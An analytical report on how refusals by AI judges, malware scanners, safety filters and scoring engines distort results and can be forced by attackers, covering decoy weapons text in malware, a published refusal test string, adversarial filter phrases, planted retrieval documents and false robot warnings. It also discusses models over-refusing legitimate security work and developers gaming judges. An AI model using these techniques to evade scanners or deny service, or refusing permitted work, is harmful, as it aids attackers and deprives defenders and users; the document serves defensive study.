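The lower end of the range is easy to get wrong. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often a safety judge changes its verdict when its instructions are reworded. For one judge, 153 of 735 pairs were malformed. The study's upper figure counts all 153 as changed verdicts, while its lower figure leaves them out. Taken literally, that lower figure is the equivalent of the 60% above, not the 55.2%. For example, if 60 of the 582 readable pairs had changed, leaving out the malformed pairs would give 10.3%, but the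 true rate could be as low as 8.2% if they all counted as unchanged.

The range can be too wide to settle a question. On the COVID-19 passages, Bellibatlu and colleagues couldn't classify 130 of the 500 pairs, so they could only place Sonnet's consistency score between 0.486 and 0.746. They published the range because a single figure would have depended on an assumption nobody could check.

A wide range of possible results can still show the direction of an effect. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether earlier messages in a conversation influence a judge's later verdicts. Its program couldn't read 28.4% of the replies from one judge, Qwen3 30B, or 22.3% of those from another, Claude Opus 4.6. The study recalculated the effect twice, first counting every unreadable reply against the effect, then counting every one in its favour. The direction was the same both times, but the size remained uncertain.

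These extremes are unlikely because they require every missing verdict to go the same way, but missing verdicts do cluster. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges could report that they were unable to assess an answer. Most of these abstentions came from one set of dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned a single criterion, how well a system recovered from an error. Excluding them would mostly remove that criterion from the results, rather than a few answers at random.

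### How refusals can make a model look safer

Suppose a model gives 200 harmful answers in 1,000, a harm rate of 20%. The judge refuses to grade half of the harmful answers and grades everything else correctly. If the program drops the ungraded answers, it counts 100 harmful answers among the remaining 900 and reports a harm rate of 11.1%.

Refusals at random would have left the reported rate at about 20%. If h is the true harm rate and a is the share of harmful answers that the judge refuses, the reported rate is

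h(1 − a) / (1 − ha),

as long as the judge refuses nothing harmless. At a = 0.9, a true harm rate of 20% becomes 2.4%.

This can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model gives 150 harmful answers, all mild enough for the judge to grade. Its reported rate is 15%, so it looks worse than the first model's 11.1%, even though its harmful answers are fewer and milder. The range from the previous section would prevent this mistake. The first model's range is 10% to 20%, and a cautious reader would use the upper end.

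The losses in a real study were much smaller. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested whether models were more willing to help with harmful requests in Somali than in English. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to give a verdict on 34 of 800 cases (4.25%). One of the study's authors, a native Somali speaker, labelled those cases by hand. The tested model had refused in 14 of them, responded unclearly in 17 and given harmful help in 3. Dropping the 34 cases would have hidden 3 harmful answers, while counting them all as harmful would have added 31 false positives.

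The judge seems to have reacted mostly to the harmful request, which was present whatever the tested model said, so the drop from 20% to 11.1% looks like a bad case rather than a typical one. The numbers could be worse for a model that complies more often, because more of the cases the judge refused to rule on would then contain harmful help.

### Who could gain from a refusal

A developer whose model gives dangerous answers could run the same test with several judges and publish the most flattering average, which might come from the judge that refused most often. Readers couldn't tell unless the developer also published the number of refusals.

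A developer could also train a model to write harmful answers in a way that triggers the judge's filter. Training against a judge could produce such answers unintentionally if the developer drops answers the judge doesn't grade, as happened with Composer's broken tool calls.

A company selling a judge could also benefit when the judge refuses difficult cases, because the cases it does grade are easier. If customers compare judges by their accuracy on the cases each one graded, a judge that refuses often may rank higher.

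All of this is speculation about incentives. The studies described here show accidents, and none found anyone deliberately causing a judge to refuse. In the work by Menezes and colleagues, the same two questions were lost for every model, so no model could have gained by changing its answer. The blocks that Young and Moody recorded came from a filter reacting to prompts other researchers wrote. Sonnet refused ordinary passages about COVID-19, and Palmyra mislabelled answers. The models in the MedVision test lost credit when the strict program couldn't read their answers, so they had no reason to make them unreadable.

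A tested model can exploit refusals only if its answer affects whether the judge refuses. That seems likely for some judges, since they read the answer along with the question, but none of these studies measured it.

### Reporting rules and their weaknesses

Menezes and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's refusal rate for each question as well as the average score. In their own test, the per-question rates would have shown a 100% refusal rate on two safety questions, while a single rate for the whole test would have been low enough to ignore. They have since added the number of graded answers next to each average.

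Bellibatlu and colleagues report in more detail how often each judge refused, how often it refused both wordings of a request, and how often it refused only one. The last figure shows that a harmless change in wording can decide whether a case gets a verdict. When they compare judges on a task with refusals, they also recalculate the scores using only the items that every judge answered, and again with every refusal counted as a disagreement.

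Comparing judges only on the items they all answered is fair in that every judge faces the same cases. On the COVID-19 task, this left 187 of the 250 items and changed no judge's result by more than 0.008. However, the 63 excluded items may have been the hardest or most sensitive. The small change is reassuring about the items the judges answered, but it can't show how Sonnet would have judged the ones it refused.

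This objection is much more serious in safety testing. Suppose a second judge correctly grades all 1,000 answers in the earlier example and finds the true harm rate of 20%. If the comparison uses only the 900 answers that both judges graded, both judges' results give a harm rate of 11.1%. The judges agree perfectly only because the comparison excludes the second judge's correct verdicts on the worst answers.

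Adding judges can further shrink the set of items they all judged. Five judges that each refuse a different 5% of the items leave only 75% to compare. A developer who wanted to exclude the most harmful answers from the comparison could propose another judge with a strict filter, and the test would look more thorough. I therefore think the figure that includes refusals matters more than the one for shared items, even though it can penalize a judge for a request its provider blocked.

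Where possible, recovering the missing verdicts is better than using either figure. Retrying is the simplest way, but it cleared only 8 of the 131 errors Young and Moody got from gpt-oss-120b. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that assess how AI agents use tools, lists about 3.3% of its main judge calls as persistent failures and describes two rounds of retries.

When a judge refuses to grade only a few cases, people can grade them instead. *SomaliBench Eval* had an author label the 34 cases its judge refused, marked each one as hand-labelled, and included them in the published refusal rates. This supplies the missing verdicts, but the labeller had an interest in the study's result. Because the labels are marked, another Somali speaker can check them.

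## Malware written to make AI scanners refuse

The refusals in those studies of judges were accidents, but in 2026 attackers put text about nuclear and biological weapons into malicious files, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to read the rest. The two well-documented cases are a wave of poisoned software packages in June and a script aimed at a target in Ukraine. No public evidence shows that a scanner let malware through in either case because of a refusal, but the attackers seem to have expected that some scanner would.

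### The Hades packages and the GuardBreaker script

Programmers download much of their code as packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker who publishes a malicious package can reach everyone who installs it. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a June 2026 wave of such packages known as Hades. Socket, which checks packages for malware, found 37 malicious files on PyPI over one weekend and another 23 soon afterwards. Some were altered versions of real tools for genetics and patient data, while others had names that resembled misspellings of popular packages. The malware steals passwords, cloud access keys and the credentials developers use to publish packages, which it can use to spread.

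The file that does the stealing opens with a long *comment*, which is text for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program. This one contains fake instructions to an AI system and requests for help with weapons. A language model asked to inspect the file also reads the comment. The attack can succeed even if the model doesn't obey the instructions, if it refuses and stops before it reaches the harmful code.

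At the end of August, ESET reported the script from Ukraine described in the first section and named its technique GuardBreaker. ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, and says it was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program the group uses to bring in further malware. The group usually targets transport and energy companies. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the group has also passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

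It is less clear who was behind Hades. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) attributes it to TeamPCP, a criminal group that researchers had linked to earlier waves. But *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls the attribution of anything after May 12 uncertain, because someone had leaked the source code and other attackers could have adopted it. The motive in both cases is also an inference from the text, although a request for weapons advice has no other obvious purpose in a file that steals passwords.

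Earlier malware authors tried to make AI scanners return a false verdict rather than refuse. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the idea to FRUITSHELL, a script from January 2025 with a comment telling AI systems that the file was harmless and only generated prime numbers. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes another sample, found in June 2025, that contained text meant to override the model's instructions. It failed against some of the models tested.

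To get a false verdict, an attacker must get the model to accept a false claim or follow an instruction, whereas a refusal only requires triggering its safety training in the wrong context. Attackers have also tried to overload the model. ESET mentions an npm package that repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the malicious part.

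### What a refusal does to the file

An AI scanner extracts a file's text and sends it to a model with an instruction such as "look for malicious behaviour". If the model refuses, the scanner still has to handle the file, even though it has no verdict on whether the file is safe.

The mistake is easy to make because scanners commonly report a list of findings. An empty list can mean that the model read the file and found nothing wrong, or that it never read the file. If the next program blocks only files with findings, it lets through any file the model refused to analyze.

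Suppose the model misses 5% of the malicious files it reads, a decoy comment makes it refuse 30% of the time, and a second, simpler check misses 10% of malicious files. These invented figures show how much the outcome depends on the rule for handling refusals. Of 1,000 malicious files with decoys, the model refuses 300 and wrongly passes 35 of the other 700.

| What a refusal means | Malicious files let through, out of 1,000 | A harmless file that causes a refusal |
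| --- | --- | --- |
| No finding | 335 | Goes through unread |
| Quarantine | 35 | Stays blocked until someone releases it |
| Send to another check | 65 | Usually goes through after a delay |

Without decoys, the model would have let 50 files through. The decoy therefore helps the attacker greatly under the first rule and hurts the attacker under the second. It helps a little under the third, because the second check misses more files than the model does. Under that rule, forcing a refusal would hurt the attacker only if the second check missed fewer than 5% of the files sent to it.

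Many organisations run several checks on every file and block it if any check flags it. With these two checks, and assuming that their mistakes are independent, only 5 of the 1,000 files would get through without decoys. With decoys, about 34 would get through if a refusal is treated as the model not flagging the file. That is far fewer than 335, but nearly seven times as many as without decoys, because 300 files now get one check instead of two. A system with several layers can therefore lose most of the benefit of one layer without anyone noticing. Sending each refused file to an extra check, such as running it in an isolated machine and watching what it does, can make up for the one it missed.

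The rule also has to cover where the file is kept until it is checked. The Hades packages were available to install as soon as the attackers uploaded them, so any delay in checking them worked like a fail-open rule. Raj, of the security company Endor Labs, gives the times for six packages uploaded within a minute of one another on June 8. PyPI quarantined the first about 3 minutes after it appeared and the last after 23. The attackers' account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, began receiving stolen data about 20 minutes after the uploads, while the last package was still available. If a scanner had refused one of these files and sent it to a person who looked at it an hour later, the attackers would have had that hour to steal data. A company can avoid this by holding new packages outside its own systems until the check is complete, but it will get updates later.

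### How well the decoys worked

Socket's researchers write that the decoy is "not a magical bypass". Ordinary scanners can compare a file with known malicious patterns, look for scrambled code, analyse the program's structure or observe its behaviour. These methods still work if a language model refuses to discuss weapons. The researchers regard only "naive LLM-first triage systems" as exposed, meaning those that give a language model the beginning of a file before running any other check.

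The quick removal of the six packages supports this. Raj notes that the attackers uploaded them with a JavaScript tool that Python developers don't normally use for publishing, a warning sign that a scanner could detect without opening the files. But the removal shows that other kinds of detection worked, and is little evidence of what a language model would have done with the decoy.

Socket's AI scanner flagged one package in the wave. A reader of *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) asked whether the scanner had got past the forbidden text. The detection doesn't show that, because the malicious JavaScript file, which contains the forbidden text, wasn't in the package. The package held only a loader, a small program that looks for that file and runs it.

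The few direct tests have had mixed results. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that an X user asked Anthropic's model Fable to scan the Hades file and got a message that the chat had been paused. The article calls this test unscientific and expects dedicated malware scanners to be better configured. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) found that decoy comments had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in any of seven tests. These eight results, from two different models, are too few to estimate a refusal rate, and they may depend on filters around the models as well as on the models themselves.

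Tom's Hardware also imagines a developer who asks whether a package contains malware and is told that it is fine. That would be a false verdict, not a refusal. The person on X could see that the chat had stopped, so they knew they had no answer. A program is more likely to miss this, because it handles only the cases its code covers.

The largest set of tests covers hidden instructions of all kinds. Fetterman, writing for Cisco's security research group, Talos, examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This figure includes attempts to dictate a clean verdict, so it doesn't measure how often forbidden text causes a refusal. Even so, a 35% success rate would be useful to an attacker, because the comment takes only a minute to write.

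The comment also works against attackers by giving defenders something to look for. Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable because it must be in plain language. Over 15 months, at least four other attackers copied the FRUITSHELL comment word for word into nine more scripts, so a single search rule would have found them all. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of harmful packages, already notes the forbidden text in a related Hades file.

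A search rule has to be very reliable to remove the incentive, though. In the first row of the table, a decoy raises the number of files that get through from 50 to 335. Decoys would still help attackers unless the search caught more than 85% of them. Under the quarantine rule, decoys would hurt attackers even if the search caught none.

Nobody has published a count of scanners that passed a file because of a refusal. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports on GuardBreaker don't name a single model or security product that it got past. The lack of named cases is weak evidence that the trick failed, because researchers mostly study files that somebody caught. If a scanner records refusals as "no finding", its operator can't count them either.

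### Whether to blame the models or the pipelines

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, and others blame models that refuse too readily. On this view, the refusal is an error that attackers exploit, because an analyst who asks whether a file is dangerous isn't asking for help with a weapon, and a model that explains what the file does isn't providing such help.

Cisco Talos' August 2026 newsletter, *Sorry, I can't help with that*, complains that when a security team uses a model from an outside provider, the provider decides what the model will refuse, and the team can't lift a restriction in the middle of an attack. Talos accepts that refused cases should go to a person, but objects that this gives the attacker time to finish. The newsletter also reports that in tests of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work, higher reasoning settings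 sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. A team that switched to a higher setting could therefore get fewer verdicts.

These refusals can happen without an attacker. Scale Labs uses the term "Defensive Refusal Bias" for models that turn down legitimate security work, and compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable to the people who need it. It proposes, among other things, that systems verify a user's authorisation separately instead of relying on a statement in the prompt. This seems necessary because an attacker can also claim to be a defender.

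Another newsletter, Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, recommends that companies measure how often their models refuse, and suggests rerouting refused prompts to a local model without the restrictions that cause refusals. This would recover many verdicts, but it would also let attackers choose the local model to judge their file by including a decoy. If the local model is weaker, the result is the one in the third row of the table. A company considering this should test the local model on malicious files that contain decoys, because those are the files it would receive.

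The other camp blames the pipeline. Socket faults systems that pass a file to a model without marking it as untrusted data, and Fetterman wants pipelines to treat any text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. A model that made this distinction could report the weapons request as another suspicious feature of the file. But current models don't reliably separate the two, so better separation should reduce refusals but can't be relied on to prevent them all.

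ESET also argues that no single model should have "the sole authority" to decide that code is safe, and that missing output should trigger further checks. Juraj Janosik, who heads its AI work, told Help Net Security that some of the other security layers may be cheaper and more reliable than trying to solve every problem with complex AI models. ESET sells layered security products and monitoring services, so this advice suits its business. But the advice about missing output is sound regardless, and following it only requires a program to distinguish "finished, nothing found" from "did not finish".

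The two camps disagree less than they seem to, and Cisco Talos has published versions of both arguments. The pipeline seems more to blame than the model for letting the file through. An operator can change how the pipeline handles a refusal without waiting for a model provider, and the same change covers a crash, a timeout or a file too long to read. Better model judgement about forbidden subjects would not help with any of those failures, or with the test string that Anthropic publishes to make its models refuse on purpose.

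However, critics of over-cautious models are right that needless refusals create extra work. Each one sends a harmless file to a slower check or a busy person, and an operator who sees hundreds a day will be tempted to let refused files through again. ESET warns that attackers could also steer AI agents towards actions that need human approval, just to gain time while the agents wait. If a model refuses less often, operators can more easily treat each remaining refusal as suspicious.

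## Refusals forced on other people's systems

Quarantining every refused file would make a decoy useless to the malware author who wrote it. But a fail-closed rule also gives anyone who wants to stop another person's work a reason to force a refusal. For several months, one line of text was enough to do this, because Anthropic had published a test string that made its Claude models refuse.

### The refusal test string

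Many programs show a model's reply as the model produces it. Starting with the Claude 4 models, a safety classifier could cut off such a reply partway. The program then received the text so far and a field giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping, but no message to show the user. Developers had to write code to handle this case. In documentation from September 2025, Anthropic gave them a long string that triggered a refusal when used as a prompt, so they could test their code without writing a forbidden request. *The Refusal String Attack*, a post by an AI agent that later encountered the string, compares it to EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately flag so that people can test their scanners.

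The string also worked when it came from a stranger. A model receives its instructions, the conversation and any documents or search results as a single input. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could put the string, including a form field, a support ticket, a wiki page, a log file and a shared chat.

One copy of the string could keep blocking a conversation because a program normally resends the earlier messages with each new one. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused turn and warned that refusals would otherwise continue. Frichette regards this as a risk in how developers connect Claude to untrusted text, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. That seems a little generous to Anthropic, since a test setting that only the developer could switch on would have served the same purpose as the string.

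### Who used the string

The blogger Aphyr added the string to every page of a personal website, hoping to reduce spam from language models. In Aphyr's tests, Claude ended the chat when it read the string on a page, but only if the page marked the string as computer code. Claude often read a saved copy of a page instead of the current one, so the change would take a few days to have its full effect. The string was specific to Claude, so it could have stopped only part of the spam.

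In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors used the string against TomWikiAssist, an automated account that ran on Claude and had written several new articles in violation of Wikipedia's rules. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the bot fell silent after the first attempt. When another editor tried about a week later, the bot carried on and complained of "targeted interference". An editor then found evidence in public code records that the bot's operator had changed the program between the two attempts.

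*The Refusal String Attack* is the bot's own account of the episode. The bot's sessions ended without an error message whenever it read its Wikipedia talk page. The logs showed usage-policy violations, which suggested that the bot had done something wrong. Removing Wikipedia from its goals didn't help, apparently because the string was already in its stored context. Finding the cause took twelve hours.

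Neither case involved an adjudicator, and the people who used the string had fairly good reasons. Frichette also describes a more worrying use, in which a user puts the string into their own session to stop a program that checks whether they follow the rules. Olejnik explains how this could defeat an automated assessment in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*. A model reads a design document and decides which checks to run. If the document's footer contains the string, the model stops before any check begins, and the record can look like a completed assessment. If the system accepts that record, it fails open, as it would for a malware decoy. Neither writer gives an example of a user doing this.

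Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026 and that the string no longer worked. The current version of Anthropic's guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, doesn't include the string. The patch removed the easiest way to force a refusal, but researchers have found other ways that Anthropic can't simply switch off.

### Making a safety filter reject harmless requests

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025, first posted in 2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao searched for short phrases that would make a safety filter block almost any request. Their attacker adds such a phrase to the victim's *prompt template*, the fixed text that an app wraps around each request. The attacker might do this by exploiting a security flaw in the app or by offering a doctored template for download.

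The search starts with an openly harmful request that the filter is likely to block. A program repeatedly swaps and deletes words, keeping versions that still get harmless requests blocked. It gives priority to short phrases that no longer resemble the original. On Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, phrases of about 30 characters made only of English words caused the filter to block over 97% of harmless requests. The table gives the share blocked when the program could use any characters.

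| Target | Phrase at the end | Phrase at the start | Phrase at a random point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, with access to the model's internals | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, without access | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5, without access | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o, without access | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did better because it reasons step by step. That is doubtful, because GPT-4o isn't one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Newer filters weren't always safer. When attackers had access to a filter's internals, a phrase inserted at a random point blocked 53.5% of requests on the first Llama Guard and 83.5% on the third.

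An attacker who can edit someone's template could also break the app, but with this method the victim may not notice the phrase and may blame the filter. Defences against it had serious drawbacks. With two of those that Zhang and colleagues tried, the filters caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones, even when no attack was under way.

### Planting a document that causes a refusal

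An attacker doesn't need access to the victim's app if it reads documents that anyone can upload. Many AI systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant ones to a model along with the user's question. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one document for each question to make the model decline to answer.

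The document opens with a paraphrase of the question, so that the search ranks it highly, and then surrounds the subject with an invented danger or legal restriction, without telling the model to refuse. If the question asks the model to identify someone, the document might present a fake record of a protective order, with specific details and a recent date. One model drafts the document, and a second model, standing in for the target, tries to answer the question with the draft among its sources. The first model revises the draft until the second refuses. This takes about nine model calls per document, and the attacker never has to test anything on the real system.

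Li and colleagues used 200 questions from each of three public datasets and tested nine models, leaving out questions that a model couldn't answer even without the attack. GPT-5.2 declined to answer between 68.5% and 94.5% of the questions, depending on the dataset. When a filter first screened new documents for hidden instructions, the average across all the models and datasets was still 62.1%. On one dataset, the same filter cut the success of an older attack, which put an instruction to refuse inside a safety warning, from 87.7% to zero on GPT-5.2. (These figures count any response that declined to answer, so some are probably abstentions rather than refusals.)

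The attacker has to know the question in advance and get a document into the collection. The researchers didn't test the attack on a live service. But a trader trying to stop an AI judge from settling a bet would already know the question.

### False alarms for robots

Filtering is even harder when the attacker's words could be a real warning. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, simulated a home robot run by a language model. The model received a picture of a room, a task such as fetching a bottle, and a transcript of nearby speech, then chose one of 25 actions. The attacker added a short warning to the transcript. In practice, someone could do this by playing the warning through a hidden loudspeaker. Stopping after an unverified warning is much like a fail-closed rule, although the robot isn't an adjudicator.

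False warnings worked better when the camera couldn't disprove them. Across all models and defences, a claim that the motor was overheating stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials, compared with 2.4% for a claim about a spill on the floor. Combining different warnings also worked better than repeating one. Two different phrases stopped the Qwen model in 90.0% of trials, compared with 45.8% for the same phrase used twice.

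Steinberg and Gal also measured a broader *disruption success rate*, the share of trials in which the robot stopped, called a person over, or merely acknowledged the warning and paused, instead of continuing its task. They tested seven sets of instructions, including one that told the model to treat all audio as unreliable. These are the results for the five most effective phrases.

| Model | Stopped, audio trusted | Disrupted, audio trusted | Stopped, audio distrusted | Disrupted, audio distrusted |
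| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 77.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45.0% | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 96.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% |

Steinberg and Gal conclude that the defences changed how the models were disrupted more than whether they were. Qwen fits this best, since instead of stopping completely, it mostly paused to explain that it would ignore the warning. But its disruption rate was only 31.5 percentage points higher with a false warning than without one, so the instruction to distrust audio seems to have caused most of the pauses by itself. The same instruction nearly eliminated disruption on Gemini, but it also made all four models ignore real hazards, with each responding to fewer than 7% of them.

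Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the language model, such as verifying a speaker's voice before the model receives the transcript, though they didn't test any. A temperature sensor in the motor could show whether the overheating claim is true.

### What a fail-closed rule gives to outsiders

Outsiders who can add to what the adjudicator reads can use a fail-closed rule to block good items. They may not need to cause a refusal. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Shield to Target* that planted text can also make a safety check run too long. If the check has a length limit, a system that fails open at that limit lets unsafe actions through, while one that fails closed denies service to legitimate users.

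Suppose an online shop has a model recheck a product listing after each new customer review, and hides the listing if the model refuses. A rival posts a review that makes the model refuse. The listing sells $200 worth of goods a day, and a quarter of any lost sales go to the rival. If a person takes two days to restore the listing, the rival gains $100 in sales from one review. If the person takes an hour, the rival gains about $2. The shop can remove most of the incentive by restoring listings faster, even if the model refuses just as often.

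The shop could also check the seller's text separately from the reviews. Then only the seller could cause a refusal that hid the listing, and sellers rarely want to hide their own products. This doesn't work for an adjudicator that has to read other people's text, such as a moderator of a group chat or a judge that searches the web.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recommends a safety filter that also reads images, because attackers can hide harmful requests in them, but warns that it refuses more harmless material too. Extending a filter can therefore make blocking easier, and an attacker who can't get a harmful answer may still be able to make the system refuse ordinary requests.

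### What the remedies leave open

Removing known triggers from the input is easy, and the Wikipedia episode suggests that it can work. The bot's operator added code that replaced the string before Claude read it, which would explain why the second attempt failed. But the version that the bot proposed for other users covered only web pages and search results, so a copy of the string in an email might still have got through. Filtering also requires a recognizable pattern, and the documents that Li and colleagues planted don't have one. Removing words such as "stop" from a robot's transcript would also remove real warnings.

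Resetting the conversation clears a trigger from its history, but the program will hit the trigger again if it rereads the same page. Removing the refused text can also remove part of the case. If an assessor drops the page containing the trigger and approves the rest of the document, the submitter can control what it skips. Olejnik also advises keeping cases separate, so that one refusal can't stop a whole batch.

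Operators can set an alert for a sudden rise in refusals, but they have to count refusals separately from errors because Anthropic reports refusals as successes, even in a batch of requests. Such an alert would catch someone who blocked hundreds of requests, but probably not a user who stopped one compliance check on their own account. Frichette also suggests that sessions with repeated refusals be quarantined until someone has cleaned them. If an outsider caused the refusals, the quarantine would lock out the victim, which may be what the attacker wanted.

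A second route is to retry the refused case on another model, which may give a verdict. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a feature that does this automatically with another Claude model. For some kinds of refusal Anthropic recommends no second model, so by default the refusal stands. It also stands if the second model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, so an attacker who caused enough refusals might block the fallback too. After a switch, the conversation normally stays with the second model for about an hour. One planted trigger could therefore send later requests in the conversation to a model that may be less capable.

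The second model may also refuse for the same reason as the first. On one of Li and colleagues' datasets, documents written to attack the small model Llama-3-8B stopped DeepSeek-V3.2 from answering 85.2% of questions and GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3%. Even with the least possible overlap, both models would refuse roughly two-thirds of the questions. Having a model check each refusal barely lowered GPT-5.2's rate on that dataset, from 76.3% to 75.9%, because the planted document gave a plausible reason to refuse.

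Olejnik recommends recording a stopped assessment as incomplete and then trying another method, such as a filter that doesn't use a language model. An attacker can't make a fixed rule refuse, but the rule can decide only simple cases, and a person will probably have to decide the rest. In the shop example, the rival gains little as long as someone restores the listing within an hour, but a rival who gets hundreds of listings hidden at once could bring back the two-day wait.

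## Student essays that a scoring engine cannot score

Texas uses software to score most of the essays and short answers on its state school tests (STAAR). If the software can't score an answer, the answer either gets a zero or goes to a human reader, depending on what the software detected. The school district can later ask for another reading, which can raise the score but not lower it.

### How the engine scores an answer

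The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the *automated scoring engine* that the state introduced in December 2023. Its developers train it separately for each question, on answers that people have scored. It measures features such as spelling, grammar, sentence variety and meaning, and predicts the score a person would give. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the agency gathered 3,000 answers to develop the system and had people score them in two rounds.

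The Texas Education Agency's technical study *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the scoring in more detail. An essay can earn 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions, such as spelling and grammar. Each total is the sum of two readers' marks, so the developers train one model to imitate the first reader and another to imitate the second. After people scored a sample of that spring's answers, the developers retrained the models on the sample and rescored every answer.

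The engine also produces a *confidence value*, an estimate of how likely its score is to match a person's. The developers fit this estimate on answers that had both an engine score and a human score. The engine reports it as a percentile, and answers below the 10th percentile go to a person. Many of these answers fall on the border between two scores.

In a random sample of short answers, the engine's score matched the human score 87.1% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 84.8% of the time. The engine matched people less often on essays, giving exactly the same mark for ideas on 49% to 59% of them, depending on the grade.

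### Zeros and human readers

The engine gives some essays a *condition code* instead of a score. The table shows the share of essays that received each code in spring 2024.

| What the engine detects | What happens next | Share of essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing written | Zero | 0.2% |
| Only words such as "I don't know", or only symbols | Zero | 1.1% |
| Mostly Spanish | Zero | 0.1% |
| Eight words or fewer | Zero | 4.7% |
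| Mostly the same text repeated | Zero | Under 0.1% |
| At least 80% copied from the passage, question or directions | Zero | 3.9% |
| Too many words that weren't in the training answers | Expert reader | 0.2% |
| An odd score, such as a high one for a very short essay | Expert reader | 0.9% |
| A resemblance to answers that human readers had coded | Expert reader | Under 0.1% |

About 10% of essays, some 320,000, received one of the first six codes and scored zero without a human reading them. In third grade the share was nearly 16%. Parents could easily misunderstand this, because the agency's 2023 explanation says that answers with condition codes go to trained human scorers.

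In this report's terms, a condition code is a non-answer and the zero is its fallback payoff. The zero is usually fair, since a blank page would earn nothing from a human reader either. But the study gives human scores only for the three codes that send an essay to a human reader, so it can't show how often the other six are wrong. The copying rule, for example, could give a zero to a student who quoted most of a passage and then added a few good sentences.

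People scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers that spring, and their scores replaced the engine's. About 10% of all answers were randomly chosen for people to score as a check, 2% went to people because of a condition code, and 16% because of low confidence. The low-confidence share reached 16% because the original and retrained models each flagged about a tenth of the answers, and the two sets only partly overlapped.

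### Whether it pays to confuse the engine

A student who expects a human reader to be kinder than the engine has a reason to write something the engine can't score. Gibberish won't help, because experts gave a zero for ideas to at least 97% of the essays with too many unfamiliar words. An essay that the engine scores with low confidence is more promising, but human readers weren't consistently kinder to those essays either. These are the average marks out of 10 for ideas and conventions combined.

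| Grade | Human readers | Engine, same essays | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.31 | 4.40 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 3.59 | 4.11 | −0.52 |
| 5 | 4.42 | 4.84 | −0.42 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.09 | −0.09 |
| 7 | 5.65 | 5.70 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 4.93 | 4.74 | +0.19 |
| 9 | 4.94 | 4.61 | +0.33 |
| 10 | 4.20 | 3.97 | +0.23 |

Across all 531,613 essays, human readers gave scores about 0.03 points lower than the engine's on average, so a typical student would gain nothing by forcing a human reading. Individual students could still gain or lose a lot, because the human and engine marks for ideas differed by at least 2 points on 10% to 29% of these essays, depending on the grade. A student with a good but unusual essay might well score higher with a human reader.

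Students would find this hard to exploit, because they see neither the engine's score nor its confidence value before they hand in the essay. Confusing the engine can also lower a student's mark, because the human reader sees the same strange essay. A malware author avoids this problem, since a decoy comment doesn't change what the program does. There seems to be no public record of a student deliberately forcing a non-answer from an essay-scoring engine.

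Students with odd but good essays lose marks if the engine automatically gives them a zero. The study suggests that Texas could stop having people read answers that the engine codes as containing unfamiliar words, which would have avoided about 65,000 readings in spring 2024. Nearly all of those answers deserved a zero, but about 3% of the 1,868 third-grade essays among them earned marks for ideas. An automatic zero would have taken marks from around 50 children.

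The state has a financial interest in automated scoring, because it estimates that scoring everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. It does pay people to score every answer on the Spanish-language version of STAAR.

### The refundable rescore fee

A district can request a human rescore on its own initiative or on behalf of a parent. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, the district pays $50 if the score doesn't improve and nothing if it does. The agency doesn't allow a review to lower a score, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), so the district risks only the fee.

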